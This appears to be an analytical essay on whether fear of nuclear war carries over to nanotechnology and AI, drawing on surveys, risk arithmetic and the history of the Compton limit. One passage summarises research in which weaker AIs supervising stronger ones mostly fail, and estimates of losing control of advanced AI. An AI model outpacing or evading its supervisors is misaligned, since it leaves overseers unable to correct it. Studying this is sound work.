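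*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on America, provided a partial test in November 1983. If people failed to act because their feelings were dulled, a vivid film might have moved them to act. People did think more about nuclear war afterwards, including those who had not watched, and some were more worried. But studies repeatedly found no change in their views on arms control or defence spending, and the extra thinking faded within several weeks. Some people rang a toll-free number or contacted antinuclear groups, mostly for information. The film offered no way to prevent a war, so the lack of widespread protest fits Fiske's explanation at least as well as Lifton's.

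People who do nothing about nuclear weapons also have different reasons for doing nothing. A preliminary survey from the 1980s sorted respondents by attitude. "Deterrentists" trusted the weapons and reported some anxiety. "Altruistic fatalists" thought nuclear war quite possible and impossible to prevent, but reported little anxiety. "Romanticists" relied on human goodness to prevent it and hardly thought about it. The first group tolerates the risk in the regulators' sense, since its members see a benefit and trust the controls. The second is resigned, and the third barely acknowledges the danger. Only the deterrentists' habit of tolerance could carry over to AI, and it comes from a theory about retaliation that has little application to machines.

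More recent research does not settle the question. A search for studies published since 1987 by Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), reported in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 suitable articles. Only 22% reported samples representative of the general population, and four studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans beforehand. Numbing came up repeatedly as a mechanism, but effects on other technologies did not come up repeatedly. One of the scales described in the review measures numbing partly by asking whether people try to learn about nuclear war or discuss it, so it could make people who are merely busy appear numb.

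People could do nothing about both nuclear war and AI without the first habit having produced the second. Nuclear activists tended to be active on other issues and to feel in control of their lives generally. A person who lacks that feeling would probably not act on either issue, even if living with nuclear weapons had taught her nothing. She would have learned inaction only if living with nuclear weapons had convinced her that ordinary people cannot influence dangerous technologies.

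### The nuclear risk as a precedent

Even people who have not grown numb to risk can argue from precedent that society already bears some chance of a nuclear catastrophe, so it can bear a similar chance from AI.

Living with one risk is a poor reason to accept another, because the risks add up. For example, if nuclear war has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the chance over 50 years is about 22%. If AI brings an independent danger of the same size, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 39%. The woman who collected signatures for the nuclear freeze might well say that the nuclear danger alone was already too much. People who accept AI risk because they already live with nuclear weapons also assume that the nuclear risk is acceptable, which she was disputing.

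*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) describes how societies come to live with a dangerous technology without anyone reasoning from precedent. When the atomic bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, and some for a world government. But President Truman was only half persuaded of the danger, and Stalin seems never to have considered giving up the weapon. By the time people widely recognised the threat, governments had organised their defence around the bomb, and getting rid of it had become difficult and expensive.

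Each generation faces a gamble that looks fairly good. Nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, but if deterrence fails, the war will be much worse, and most of the people it would harm live in other countries or have not been born. If deterrence has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, a president who serves eight years faces about a 4% risk, although the risk over 300 years is about 78%. Voters may also focus on the near term. In the 1980s, Howard Schuman and his colleagues found that people regarded nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and unemployment as a present problem.

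The same could happen with AI. Each more powerful system would bring in money, and the chance that any one of them would cause a disaster might always look small. Some people think AI is different because humanity would have to get through the danger only once, after which a well-designed system would keep everyone safe. That depends on whether engineers can solve the problem of control once or must solve it again for each new system.

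If people do come to tolerate AI in this way, it will be because they depend on it. That could happen even if no one had ever built a nuclear weapon. The history of the bomb would then be a useful warning, but not an example of attitudes carrying over from nuclear weapons to AI.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The third and most natural route is through failed forecasts. People who remember them have a reason to be wary of the next person who predicts the end of the world. In 1960, for example, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. The race continued, but the bombs did not go off.

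She has a reason to trust Snow less, at any rate. How much she has learned about the risk itself is easier to see with some arithmetic. Assume that the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year and call it *p*. The chance of getting through 80 years without one is then

(1 − *p*)^80

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of one in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
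| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 45% | 39% |
| 2% | 20% | 64% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 85% |
| 5% | 2% | 92% |

By the usual statistical standard, 80 years without a nuclear war rule out annual risks above about 3.7%, because a higher risk would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a long peace. That excludes Snow's certainty of war, but not an annual risk of 1% or 2%. Over the next 50 years, the chance of a war would be about 40% at 1% a year and 64% at 2%.

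The record also provides little evidence for distinguishing between small risks. Suppose someone initially thinks an annual risk of 0.1% is as likely to be correct as one of 1%. Eighty years without nuclear war are about twice as likely under the lower figure, so she should move only from even odds to two to one in its favour, even though the two risks differ by a factor of ten.

The absence of nuclear war since the 1980s also doesn't show that the people surveyed then were wrong. A one in three chance of nuclear war over a remaining lifetime of, say, 50 years is about 0.8% a year. If that estimate was right in 1983, there was a 71% chance of reaching 2026 without a war. The gloomier estimate from Chicago, one in two, left a 55% chance, so under either estimate, avoiding war until now was the more likely outcome.

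Real risks vary over time. The Cuban missile crisis was surely more dangerous than most weeks since, and the long-run average could hide a few very risky moments or a recent rise. Also, nobody would be left to draw lessons from a war that killed everyone, though this is less of a problem for nuclear war because most nuclear wars would leave survivors.

Bostrom made a different objection in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he imagined that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. Nielsen works through this thought experiment in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but nobody could have been sure beforehand that it would be so hard. Nielsen estimates that the electricity to match a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. If physicists in the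 1930s had found a simple process that any small group could use, governments would have had no rare material to guard, and a few of the millions of people able to destroy a city would have wanted to.

If nuclear weapons had been easy to make, the same people with the same institutions would probably not have had 80 years of peace. That peace is therefore partly due to physics, which made the bomb expensive, and not to any skill at handling dangerous inventions. The thought experiment does not show that such an easily made weapon exists, but it does show why surviving a difficult one is weak evidence that people would survive an easy one. This is relevant to AI because models are easy to copy once trained.

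Nielsen thinks it is a weak defense of the survival argument to say that someone would already have stumbled on such easily made weapons if they were possible. People seldom discover dangerous weapons by chance. They find them by understanding something well enough to know where to look, so the years before anyone had that understanding provide little evidence that the weapons are impossible. This applies especially to molecular nanotechnology. Nobody has built the machines Bostrom worried about, so the absence of accidents with them is no evidence that they would be safe.

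For most of his life, Nielsen assumed that science was good on balance and that society need only restrict its obviously harmful applications. He now considers it an open question whether some discovery could be both easy to use and ruinous. This is only one case, but it shows that someone can give up a comfortable assumption based on past survival after thinking about how that survival happened.

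### Compton's limit

Some advocates use the nuclear precedent to argue for less tolerance of other risks. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air, in a reaction that would spread around the world. Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, is supposed to have said he would not go ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million.

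In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI developers calculate a comparable figure, the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI. They named it the Compton constant. Tegmark argued that it was not enough for companies to feel good about their systems, and that governments would find it easier to agree on safety rules if several companies published a figure.

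Compton's number comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, fourteen years after the test. In his own 1956 memoir, Compton describes the fear and the decision to stop unless the physicists could rule out the danger, but he doesn't give the number. Later writers have also changed it, including *The Guardian*, which reported Tegmark's proposal and gave the odds as one in three million, a ninth of what Buck wrote.

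Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability. He thought the calculations showed that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. Teller and two colleagues had set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the test. At every temperature they considered, the burning air would lose energy faster than the reactions released it, so the fire would go out. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor. The remaining risk was that they had made a mistake, and it is hard to see how anyone could have put the probability of that at three in a million.

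The physicists probably never calculated the kind of figure Tegmark wants, but they had a theory of how heat moves through air, which let them compare two quantities and see which was larger. AI developers have no similar theory for loss of control. Tegmark and his students studied games in which a weaker AI tries to supervise a stronger one. When the stronger system was far enough ahead to win about ten contests in eleven, the supervisor succeeded at best about 52% of the time. Tegmark put the Compton constant for a race to build advanced AI above 90%, but that estimate depends on how well such games represent real supervision and on how the race would go.

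Compton's reported limit of three in a million can be useful even if no one can calculate the risk precisely. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were among the least worried groups to have studied AI, yet their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, more than 1,200 times that limit. Anyone who applied the limit to AI would have to reject it even on that estimate, while anyone who applied the level of risk tolerated from nuclear arsenals might accept it. Both standards come from nuclear weapons, but Compton's covered only the chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere, not the chance that the bomb would lead to a nuclear war.

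## Nanotechnology, where the alarm found little public response

People worried about molecular nanotechnology began comparing it with nuclear weapons in 1986, when many people still feared a nuclear war between the superpowers. But when pollsters asked about nanotechnology in the early 2000s, few people were worried, and most had heard almost nothing about it. If fear of nuclear war carried over easily to new technologies, more people should have been worried about this one.

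The limited public response to the alarm about nanotechnology is some evidence that people don't connect it with nuclear war by themselves. It is much weaker evidence about how people who fear nuclear war respond when they hear the case against nanotechnology, because few people had heard it and no survey seems to have asked the same people about both technologies.

### The replicator debate

The engineer Eric Drexler started the alarm with *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book mostly about the good that molecular machines could do. He described "assemblers", which would build objects by putting molecules in place, and pointed out that an assembler could also build a copy of itself. Suppose each copy takes 1,000 seconds. The number of machines then doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine has become

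2^36 ≈ 69 billion

Drexler calculated that the replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of raw materials first. They would run out, but replicators that could feed on living things would have the whole biosphere to consume. He thought replicators were in one sense more potent than nuclear weapons because, as Bostrom also argued later, making them would not require rare isotopes.

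Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the comparison further in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He argued that nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and closely guarded information, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require mainly knowledge, so small groups could use them to do enormous harm. He also warned that a replicator could keep making copies of itself, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Joy recalled that the Manhattan Project's scientists carried on after Germany's defeat had removed their original reason for building a bomb. He urged people to give up the most dangerous research and to verify that everyone had done so, as with weapons treaties.

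Joy clearly reasoned from nuclear weapons to newer hazards. But like the veterans of the nuclear freeze, he is not typical of the public, because few people who worry about nuclear weapons study their history and then call for limits on their own profession.

Some chemists thought the machines were impossible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms they moved would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules inside cells. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which would severely limit what such machines could make. They published their exchange in 2003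 without agreeing on any important point.

Drexler revised the scenario in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), where he and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. It could use machinery that stays in one place and cannot sustain itself on natural materials. Someone would then have to build a dangerous replicator on purpose, which would be very difficult, and they would have little reason to do it. Phoenix and Drexler thought other weapons were more likely, and that people should consider the danger in the context of military competition and arms control. The revised warning is therefore less dramatic than the original but more like the warning about nuclear weapons.

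In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology for the British government. They found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. Most of their discussion of safety was about manufactured nanoparticles, which workers and consumers might inhale or absorb.

### What the public knew and feared

Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie of North Carolina State University surveyed 1,536 American adults by telephone for a study that came out the same month. According to Semiconductor Digest (2004), more than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and 40% expected it to bring more benefits than risks. The Washington Times (2004) reported that 80% were not worried about it.

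The survey also asked which of five dangers was most important to avoid. The Foresight Institute, the think tank that Drexler co-founded, reported the answers in a 2004 press release, *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology*.

| Danger | Share who most wanted to avoid it |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy to surveillance | 32% |
| A nanotechnology arms race | 24% |
| Nanoparticles building up in the body | 19% |
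| Economic disruption and job losses | 14% |
| Uncontrollable spread of self-replicating robots | 12% |

Twice as many people chose the arms race as chose the replicators. Perhaps some were thinking of the Cold War, since they already understood the danger of an arms race, but the survey had no question about this. The percentages show only how people ranked five dangers they were given, and most of those people were not worried about nanotechnology at all.

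Christine Peterson, the institute's president, said the results showed that the public had clearly heard the institute's message, including the point that deliberate abuse was a bigger issue than accidents. This is hard to believe, because most respondents said they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology.

In a British poll of 1,005 adults that year, 29% were aware of nanotechnology and about 19% could define it in some way. Times Higher Education's *UK public opinion survey reveals nanotechnology's small profile* reports that 68% of those who could define it thought it would make things better. Nick Pidgeon, who was working on the Royal Society's inquiry, was a little surprised by their optimism after the stories about grey goo.

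Very few Europeans or Americans expected nanotechnology to do harm, though Americans were more hopeful about it. *Imagining nanotechnology* (Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues, 2005) compared the views of about 15,000 Europeans and about 850 Americans, interviewed in late 2002 and early 2003. Half of the Americans and 29% of the Europeans thought nanotechnology would improve life over the next 20 years. Only 4% of Americans and 6% of Europeans thought it would make things worse, and most of the rest did not know.

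Later research found the same pattern. In *Anticipating the Perceived Risk of Nanotechnologies* (2009), Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys and found that three times as many people expected the benefits to outweigh the risks as expected the reverse. But 44% were unsure, so opinion could easily have changed. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards* (2007), Siegrist, Keller and colleagues asked 375 laypeople and 46 experts to judge 20 applications of nanotechnology and three other hazards. Both groups rated asbestos much riskier than the nanotechnology applications. Laypeople saw more risk than experts did, and in both groups distrust of government agencies and dread were associated with higher risk ratings.

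### Nuclear power is not nuclear war

A few of these studies can be used to look for a link between attitudes to nanotechnology and attitudes to nuclear technology. They show a weak link for nuclear power, and none of them measures attitudes to nuclear weapons separately.

The most direct figure comes from experiments led by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and collected in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009). In a December 2006 survey of about 1,850 Americans, those who were more concerned about environmental risks, including global warming and nuclear power, also saw slightly more risk in nanotechnology. The coefficient was 0.08 after adjustment for other influences. Squaring it shows that this concern by itself explained about 0.6% of the variation in perceived risk. People's good or bad feelings about nanotechnology had a coefficient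 of −0.33 and explained about 11%.

Kahan said in a statement from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which helped pay for the research, that Americans' gut instinct about nanotechnology "usually reflects" their views on issues such as climate change and nuclear power. A coefficient of 0.08 is weak support for "usually". The total link may be somewhat stronger, because adjusting for feelings about nanotechnology removes any influence that worked through them, and people worried about the environment had slightly worse feelings about it.

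The measure does not separate nuclear power from global warming, and it does not cover war. In a follow-up study, the nuclear question was whether living near a nuclear power plant is dangerous, so someone who trusted reactors but was terrified of missiles would have counted as unconcerned.

The data from Gaskell and colleagues have a similar limitation. Gaskell and colleagues counted how many of eight other technologies, including nuclear power, each person expected to improve life. The more technologies people were hopeful about, the more likely they were to be hopeful about nanotechnology. Among Americans who were hopeful about just two of the eight, 60% were hopeful about nanotechnology, while Europeans reached a similar level only at seven. This looks like a general disposition towards technology, and views of nuclear power may have contributed no more to it than views of mobile phones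 did.

Experts seem to have such a disposition too. In *Scientists versus Regulators* (2014), Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues surveyed 404 specialists in the United States and Canada. Those who thought technologies in general were risky also saw more risk in nanotechnology. Among the scientists and engineers who developed nanomaterials, 81% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 58% of the specialists who worked in regulation.

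Macoubrie (2005), in *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government*, found that people drew their own analogies with asbestos, dioxin, Agent Orange and nuclear power. Nuclear weapons were not the obvious choice. This fits what Visschers and colleagues found in the Netherlands, that people compared a new hazard with things of the same kind. For example, someone who learns that tiny particles might damage her lungs will naturally think of asbestos.

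### How information divided people

Earlier polls had found that those who knew most about nanotechnology liked it best, so some researchers expected support to grow as knowledge spread. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) also tested this expectation in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* and found no evidence for it.

Before giving their opinions, about 350 people in the 2006 survey read one short paragraph on the possible benefits of nanotechnology and another on its possible risks. Their average view of benefits relative to risks was almost the same as that of people who had read nothing (2.65 against 2.66 on a four-point scale). But the effect of the information depended on people's values. Among those who had read nothing, communitarians, who put collective interests first, were slightly more favourable than individualists, who prize free markets (2.70 against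 2.62). Among those who had read the paragraphs, communitarians were clearly less favourable than individualists (2.54 against 2.73).

The researchers attribute this to cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risks that fit one's values. Individualists doubt many environmental dangers because accepting them would justify restrictions on business. People with communitarian or egalitarian values are more suspicious of industry and readier to believe it causes harm. Kahan suspected that the conclusion drawn from the earlier polls reversed cause and effect, because technology enthusiasts tend to hear about new technologies first.

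Cultural cognition can therefore also produce a correlation without any carry-over. Someone who distrusts industry might oppose a nuclear power station and a nanotechnology factory for the same reason. This account fits nuclear weapons less well, because governments own them and people with very different values may fear an enemy's missiles.

The choice of messenger could be a problem for advocates, though. In a second experiment, with about 1,600 people, the researchers attributed the arguments for and against nanotechnology to fictional experts. People tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, even when that expert took the position they would otherwise have resisted. If everyone warning about nanotechnology looked like an antinuclear campaigner, individualists might dismiss the warning because of who gave it.

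Participants in the 2006 experiment read about sunscreen, stain-resistant clothing, materials that might be harmful to breathe in and invisible monitoring devices. They read nothing about self-replicating machines or a danger to civilisation. The experiment therefore shows how people react to information about an industry. The risk of extinction might divide them along other lines, or not at all.

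### An article about biological and chemical weapons

A third experiment, in April 2008, came closest to testing carry-over. About 1,600 Americans each read one of four invented newspaper stories. All four contained the same balanced information about nanotechnology, but each emphasised a different use. One story was about consumer goods, and another was about detecting and defeating attacks with biological or chemical weapons, which should have made nanotechnology look like a protection against danger.

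People who read about the weapons nevertheless judged nanotechnology riskier relative to its benefits, averaging 3.26 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.06 for those who read about consumer goods. Kahan's team suggested that the story made readers anxious, and that this anxiety affected their judgment of nanotechnology. If so, this would be affect generalisation, and mildly encouraging for someone who hopes that a reminder of nuclear war would make people more concerned about a new technology.

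The experiment had no neutral story, however, so perhaps the story about consumer goods made nanotechnology seem harmless and the one about weapons changed nothing. Readers of the weapons story averaged only 0.13 points higher than readers of a story about monitoring pollution, who averaged 3.13. People may also have reasoned that a technology with military uses is dangerous, without the story having put them in a bad mood. And because the weapons were not nuclear, the result supports the general idea that fear of weapons can spread, but does not test whether fear of nuclear war does.

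### Why so few people were alarmed

The simplest explanation for the weak public response is low awareness, which persisted. The polling firm Peter D. Hart Research found that the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about nanotechnology fell from 10% in 2006 to 6% in 2007, according to the EPA's *Public Involvement Network News*. By then, manufacturers were selling an estimated $50 billion of goods involving nanotechnology a year. In the survey reported in SCIMEP's *Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology* (2015), 74% of respondents were still uninformed, and 59% said nanotechnology was not an important issue.

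The public could learn little about nanotechnology from newspapers. Gaskell and colleagues found only 110 articles about it in the *New York Times* between 1990 and 2003, about eight a year, and 66 in the London *Independent*. When coverage of the risks grew in 2002 and 2003, three sources dominated it: Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, a report by the campaigning organisation ETC Group and a speech by Prince Charles. Many people who came across the danger of runaway replicators probably did so through Crichton's thriller.

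Nanotechnology's supporters feared that such stories would cause a panic. An essay in the NISE Network's *Public Perception* describes their concern about "nanophobia" and calls it a distraction from more sober questions about health, privacy and jobs. No such panic appeared in the surveys.

Another explanation is that nothing had visibly gone wrong. Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009) concluded in *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology* that people saw little risk because they lacked vivid, frightening images of the hazards, and that news of actual harm could change this. Nanotechnology, like AI, had no real image of disaster comparable to the mushroom cloud, and Crichton's readers could picture only a fictional one.

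The meaning of "nanotechnology" had also changed. Drexler had used it for molecular machines, but by the early 2000s governments and companies applied it to almost anything made or controlled at the scale of billionths of a metre, so people who looked it up would have found products such as sunscreen. In *Nanophobia phobia*, a writer for the Foresight Institute urged the institute to keep stressing the difference between atomically precise manufacturing and loose nanoparticles.

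This explanation is probably right about regulators and journalists, but it is less certain for the public. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology researchers speak out* reports that 48% of surveyed nanotechnology researchers agreed that ordinary people think of nanotechnology as very small robots. If those researchers were right, many people pictured machines and still were not frightened. They may have imagined robots that repair the body, since 57% of Cobb and Macoubrie's respondents chose medical advances as the most important benefit.

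Scientific doubt must have mattered too, mostly through officials and science reporters. Unlike people who had heard nothing about nanotechnology, they had followed the argument about fat fingers, and they had little reason to spread a warning that a Nobel laureate and the Royal Society did not believe. The doubt has never gone away. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* found little consensus about whether such manufacturing is feasible or when, if ever, it might be developed. People who stay calm about a machine that may be impossible may be judging it correctly.

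### What specialists thought

Some specialists took the danger very seriously all the same. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons using molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
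| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The participants thought nanotechnology weapons were about as likely as nuclear wars to kill a billion people, and five times as likely to cause extinction. They also thought these weapons were ten times as likely as nanotechnology accidents to cause extinction, which agrees with Drexler's revision. But this was an informal survey of people who had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe, and their estimates for a machine that nobody had built can only have been rough guesses.

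It seems to be the most recent survey of specialists to give separate figures for nanotechnology. The extinction forecasts published from the 2022 tournament cover nuclear weapons, AI and pathogens, with no separate estimate for nanotechnology. Specialists appear to have lost interest in nanotechnology as they focused more on AI, although I know of no study measuring this shift.

### A warning that most people never heard

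Even if nuclear concern carried over very strongly, these polls might have missed it. Suppose half the population feared nuclear war, 5% had heard the case against replicators, and hearing it made people who feared nuclear war 40 percentage points more likely to worry about nanotechnology. If having heard the argument was unrelated to fearing nuclear war, the share of the whole population who were worried would rise by

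0.5 × 0.05 × 40 = 1 percentage point

A survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a change that small would be indistinguishable from sampling error. To detect it, a pollster would have had to find people who had heard the argument and also ask them about nuclear war.

In the 2006 survey, 83% of the people who had heard most about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks. This does not show whether concern about nuclear war carries over to nanotechnology, because nobody asked them whether they had heard about replicators or feared nuclear war. They may also have read about nanotechnology because they already liked technology.

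Although polls show little alarm about nanotechnology, concern about nuclear war may have carried over a good deal among people who work on such dangers. Joy applied the lesson of the bomb to nanotechnology, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded by Manhattan Project veterans, later added new technologies to its concerns.

AI should be a better test because far more people know what it is, so advocates could not blame a weak response on its obscurity. The best time to look for carryover to nanotechnology was probably 1986, when Drexler's book was new and the Cold War had not ended. The first large surveys came about sixteen years later, when fewer people feared nuclear war.

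## Scientists, funders and officials who moved from nuclear weapons to AI

Like Bill Joy, specialists and officials can carry their concern over to a new hazard in ways that most people cannot. A nuclear analyst can get a job at an institute that works on AI, a foundation can open a second programme, and a diplomat can reuse the wording of an old treaty, even if they are no more afraid than before.

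Some well-known people and organisations moved from nuclear weapons to AI, but several others cited as examples started with AI or something else. A striking advance or accident in AI often prompted those who did move. Their experience with nuclear weapons seems to have affected what they proposed to do about AI more than whether they noticed it.

### The Doomsday Clock

Scientists from the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the magazine put a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. For sixty years the *Bulletin* moved the hand mainly in response to bomb tests, arms races and treaties.

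In January 2007 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from seven minutes to midnight to five, citing climate change as one reason and calling it nearly as dire a danger as nuclear weapons. The Bulletin also discussed engineered pathogens and nanotechnology at the time, though by nanotechnology it mostly meant tiny weapons, such as insect-sized missiles, rather than the self-replicating machines Eric Drexler had described. It added AI to its concerns during the following decade, partly through its attention to autonomous weapons.

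The Doomsday Clock has stood at 85 seconds to midnight since 27 January 2026, closer than ever. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) lists the dangers the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited: nuclear war, climate change, the potential misuse of biotechnology, and the growing use of AI without adequate controls. The Bulletin's own statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), covers AI under "disruptive technologies". That part opens with the growth of investment in AI and the public debate about whether language models are accurate enough for critical work, which is rather mild compared with the 2023 extinction statement.

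The Bulletin broadened the Clock's subject partly by recruiting specialists in climate, biology and computer security to the board that sets it, so the Clock's history is weak evidence that nuclear concern spreads to other hazards. The Bulletin also had a practical reason to cover more than nuclear war. In 1991, as the Cold War ended, it had set the Clock back to 17 minutes to midnight, and a magazine about nuclear war presumably then had a harder time finding readers and donors.

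The Clock combines every threat the board considers into a single time, so it doesn't show how worried the board is about AI. It might well have stood at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026 even if the board had left AI off the list.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has also published doubts about comparing AI to nuclear weapons. A 2024 article noted that Elon Musk considered AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The article accepted that the nuclear analogy offers some lessons, then discussed how the two technologies differ.

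### Who began with nuclear weapons

The astronomer Martin Rees comes closest to following the path that advocates hope for. He has long admired Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project when it became clear that Germany had no bomb and later helped found the Pugwash conferences on disarmament. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees moved from the dangers of the Cold War to those of biotechnology, nanotechnology and other new sciences, and gave civilisation no better than an even chance of reaching 2100 without a serious setback.

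In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Rees had a long interest in nuclear weapons, but Price wrote in the *New York Times* in 2013 that the idea for the centre grew out of a conversation about AI. During a taxi ride in Copenhagen, Tallinn had said he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

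Nick Bostrom seems to have come to existential risk through philosophy rather than through nuclear weapons. His doctoral thesis was about the philosophy of probability, and he was writing about superintelligence by the late 1990s. *Existential Risks* uses nuclear war as an example, but describes it and asteroid strikes as mere preludes to the dangers of the twenty-first century.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, Max Tegmark and three others founded in 2014, started with AI and ran its main nuclear campaigns later. It listed nuclear weapons among its concerns from early on, but its first big project was an AI safety research programme, for which Musk gave $10 million in January 2015. In 2016 it backed a decision by the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to keep pension money out of companies that make nuclear weapons, and in 2017 it collected thousands of scientists' signatures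 in support of a UN ban on the weapons. That year it also gave its first award to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who had refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis.

If concern carried over at the institute, it went from AI to nuclear weapons. Or perhaps nothing carried over, and its founders cared about anything that might end civilisation, which would be the specialists' equivalent of a general risk disposition.

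### Reagan and Kissinger

On 4 June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. A few days later, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms control, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told Reagan a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think."

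Fred Kaplan tells this story in *Dark Territory* (2016) and says the question led to National Security Decision Directive 145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The directive set out a policy for protecting the government's telecommunications and computers from intruders.

Reagan went from watching *WarGames*, a film about nuclear war, to signing a directive on computer security in fifteen months. This is about as direct a case of carry-over as we are likely to find, but fear of nuclear war led him to ask about hacking, the part of the story his generals already knew how to investigate. The film also has a machine that pursues the goal its builders gave it and will not stop when they want it to, which is close to the control argument about AI. The directive does not address that problem.

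Worry about hacking also predated the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had described the vulnerability of shared computers in 1967, and the screenwriters consulted him. Reagan's question gave specialists like Ware a hearing they had lacked.

Henry Kissinger, who made his name in 1957 with *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, became interested in AI in his nineties. In a June 2018 essay for *The Atlantic*, he recalled that he had been about to skip a conference session on AI because it lay outside his usual concerns. He stayed because a speaker described a program that would soon challenge the world's best players of the board game Go.

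Henry Kissinger's 2018 essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* mainly compared AI with the printing press and the Enlightenment. Nuclear strategy became more prominent in his later work on AI. In October 2023, a few weeks before he died at 100, he and the political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs*. They looked at how the superpowers had avoided nuclear war for lessons that the United States and China could apply to AI. By his own account, a game-playing program had drawn Kissinger to AI, and he then used what he knew about nuclear weapons to work out what governments should do about it.

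### Whether the money moved

Private grants for work on nuclear weapons come to only a few tens of millions of dollars a year in the United States, so one large donor can change the field by arriving or leaving. These four have paid for work on both hazards:

| Funder | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | A leading funder for decades, until it announced its exit in 2021 | Helped to launch a $500 million programme by ten foundations in 2025 |
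| Open Philanthropy | About $3 million for research on nuclear winter in 2017 | Hundreds of millions of dollars since 2015 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Opened a fund for nuclear weapons policy in 2022 | Was already advising donors on AI |
| Future of Life Institute | Later paid for research on the effects of nuclear war | Research grants since 2015 |

Only MacArthur moved from nuclear weapons to AI, and it did not transfer the money directly. The foundation decided to leave the nuclear field after outside evaluators found no clear path to its main goal of ending the production of material for bombs. Its AI programme came four years later and is largely about jobs, education, democracy and culture. MacArthur's stated reason for leaving had nothing to do with AI, although the funding totals alone could suggest that AI had taken money from nuclear weapons.

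The other three took up AI before nuclear weapons or at the same time, and their nuclear grants were new money for a field that was losing its biggest donor. Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grants at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, helped to bring in some of that money. He continued his work on nuclear weapons after moving to Longview, where many of the donors were interested in AI and other threats to humanity's future.

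Funding for nuclear policy can also support work on AI without any donor choosing to fund that work. Christopher David LaRoche holds a fellowship in the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme named after the Stanton Foundation, which funds nuclear security research. In October 2026 he was a guest on a podcast with Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons analyst. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), they discussed why leading figures in AI so often compare it with nuclear weapons. They agreed that governing AI at home was more urgent, and that countries should do this before attempting international frameworks.

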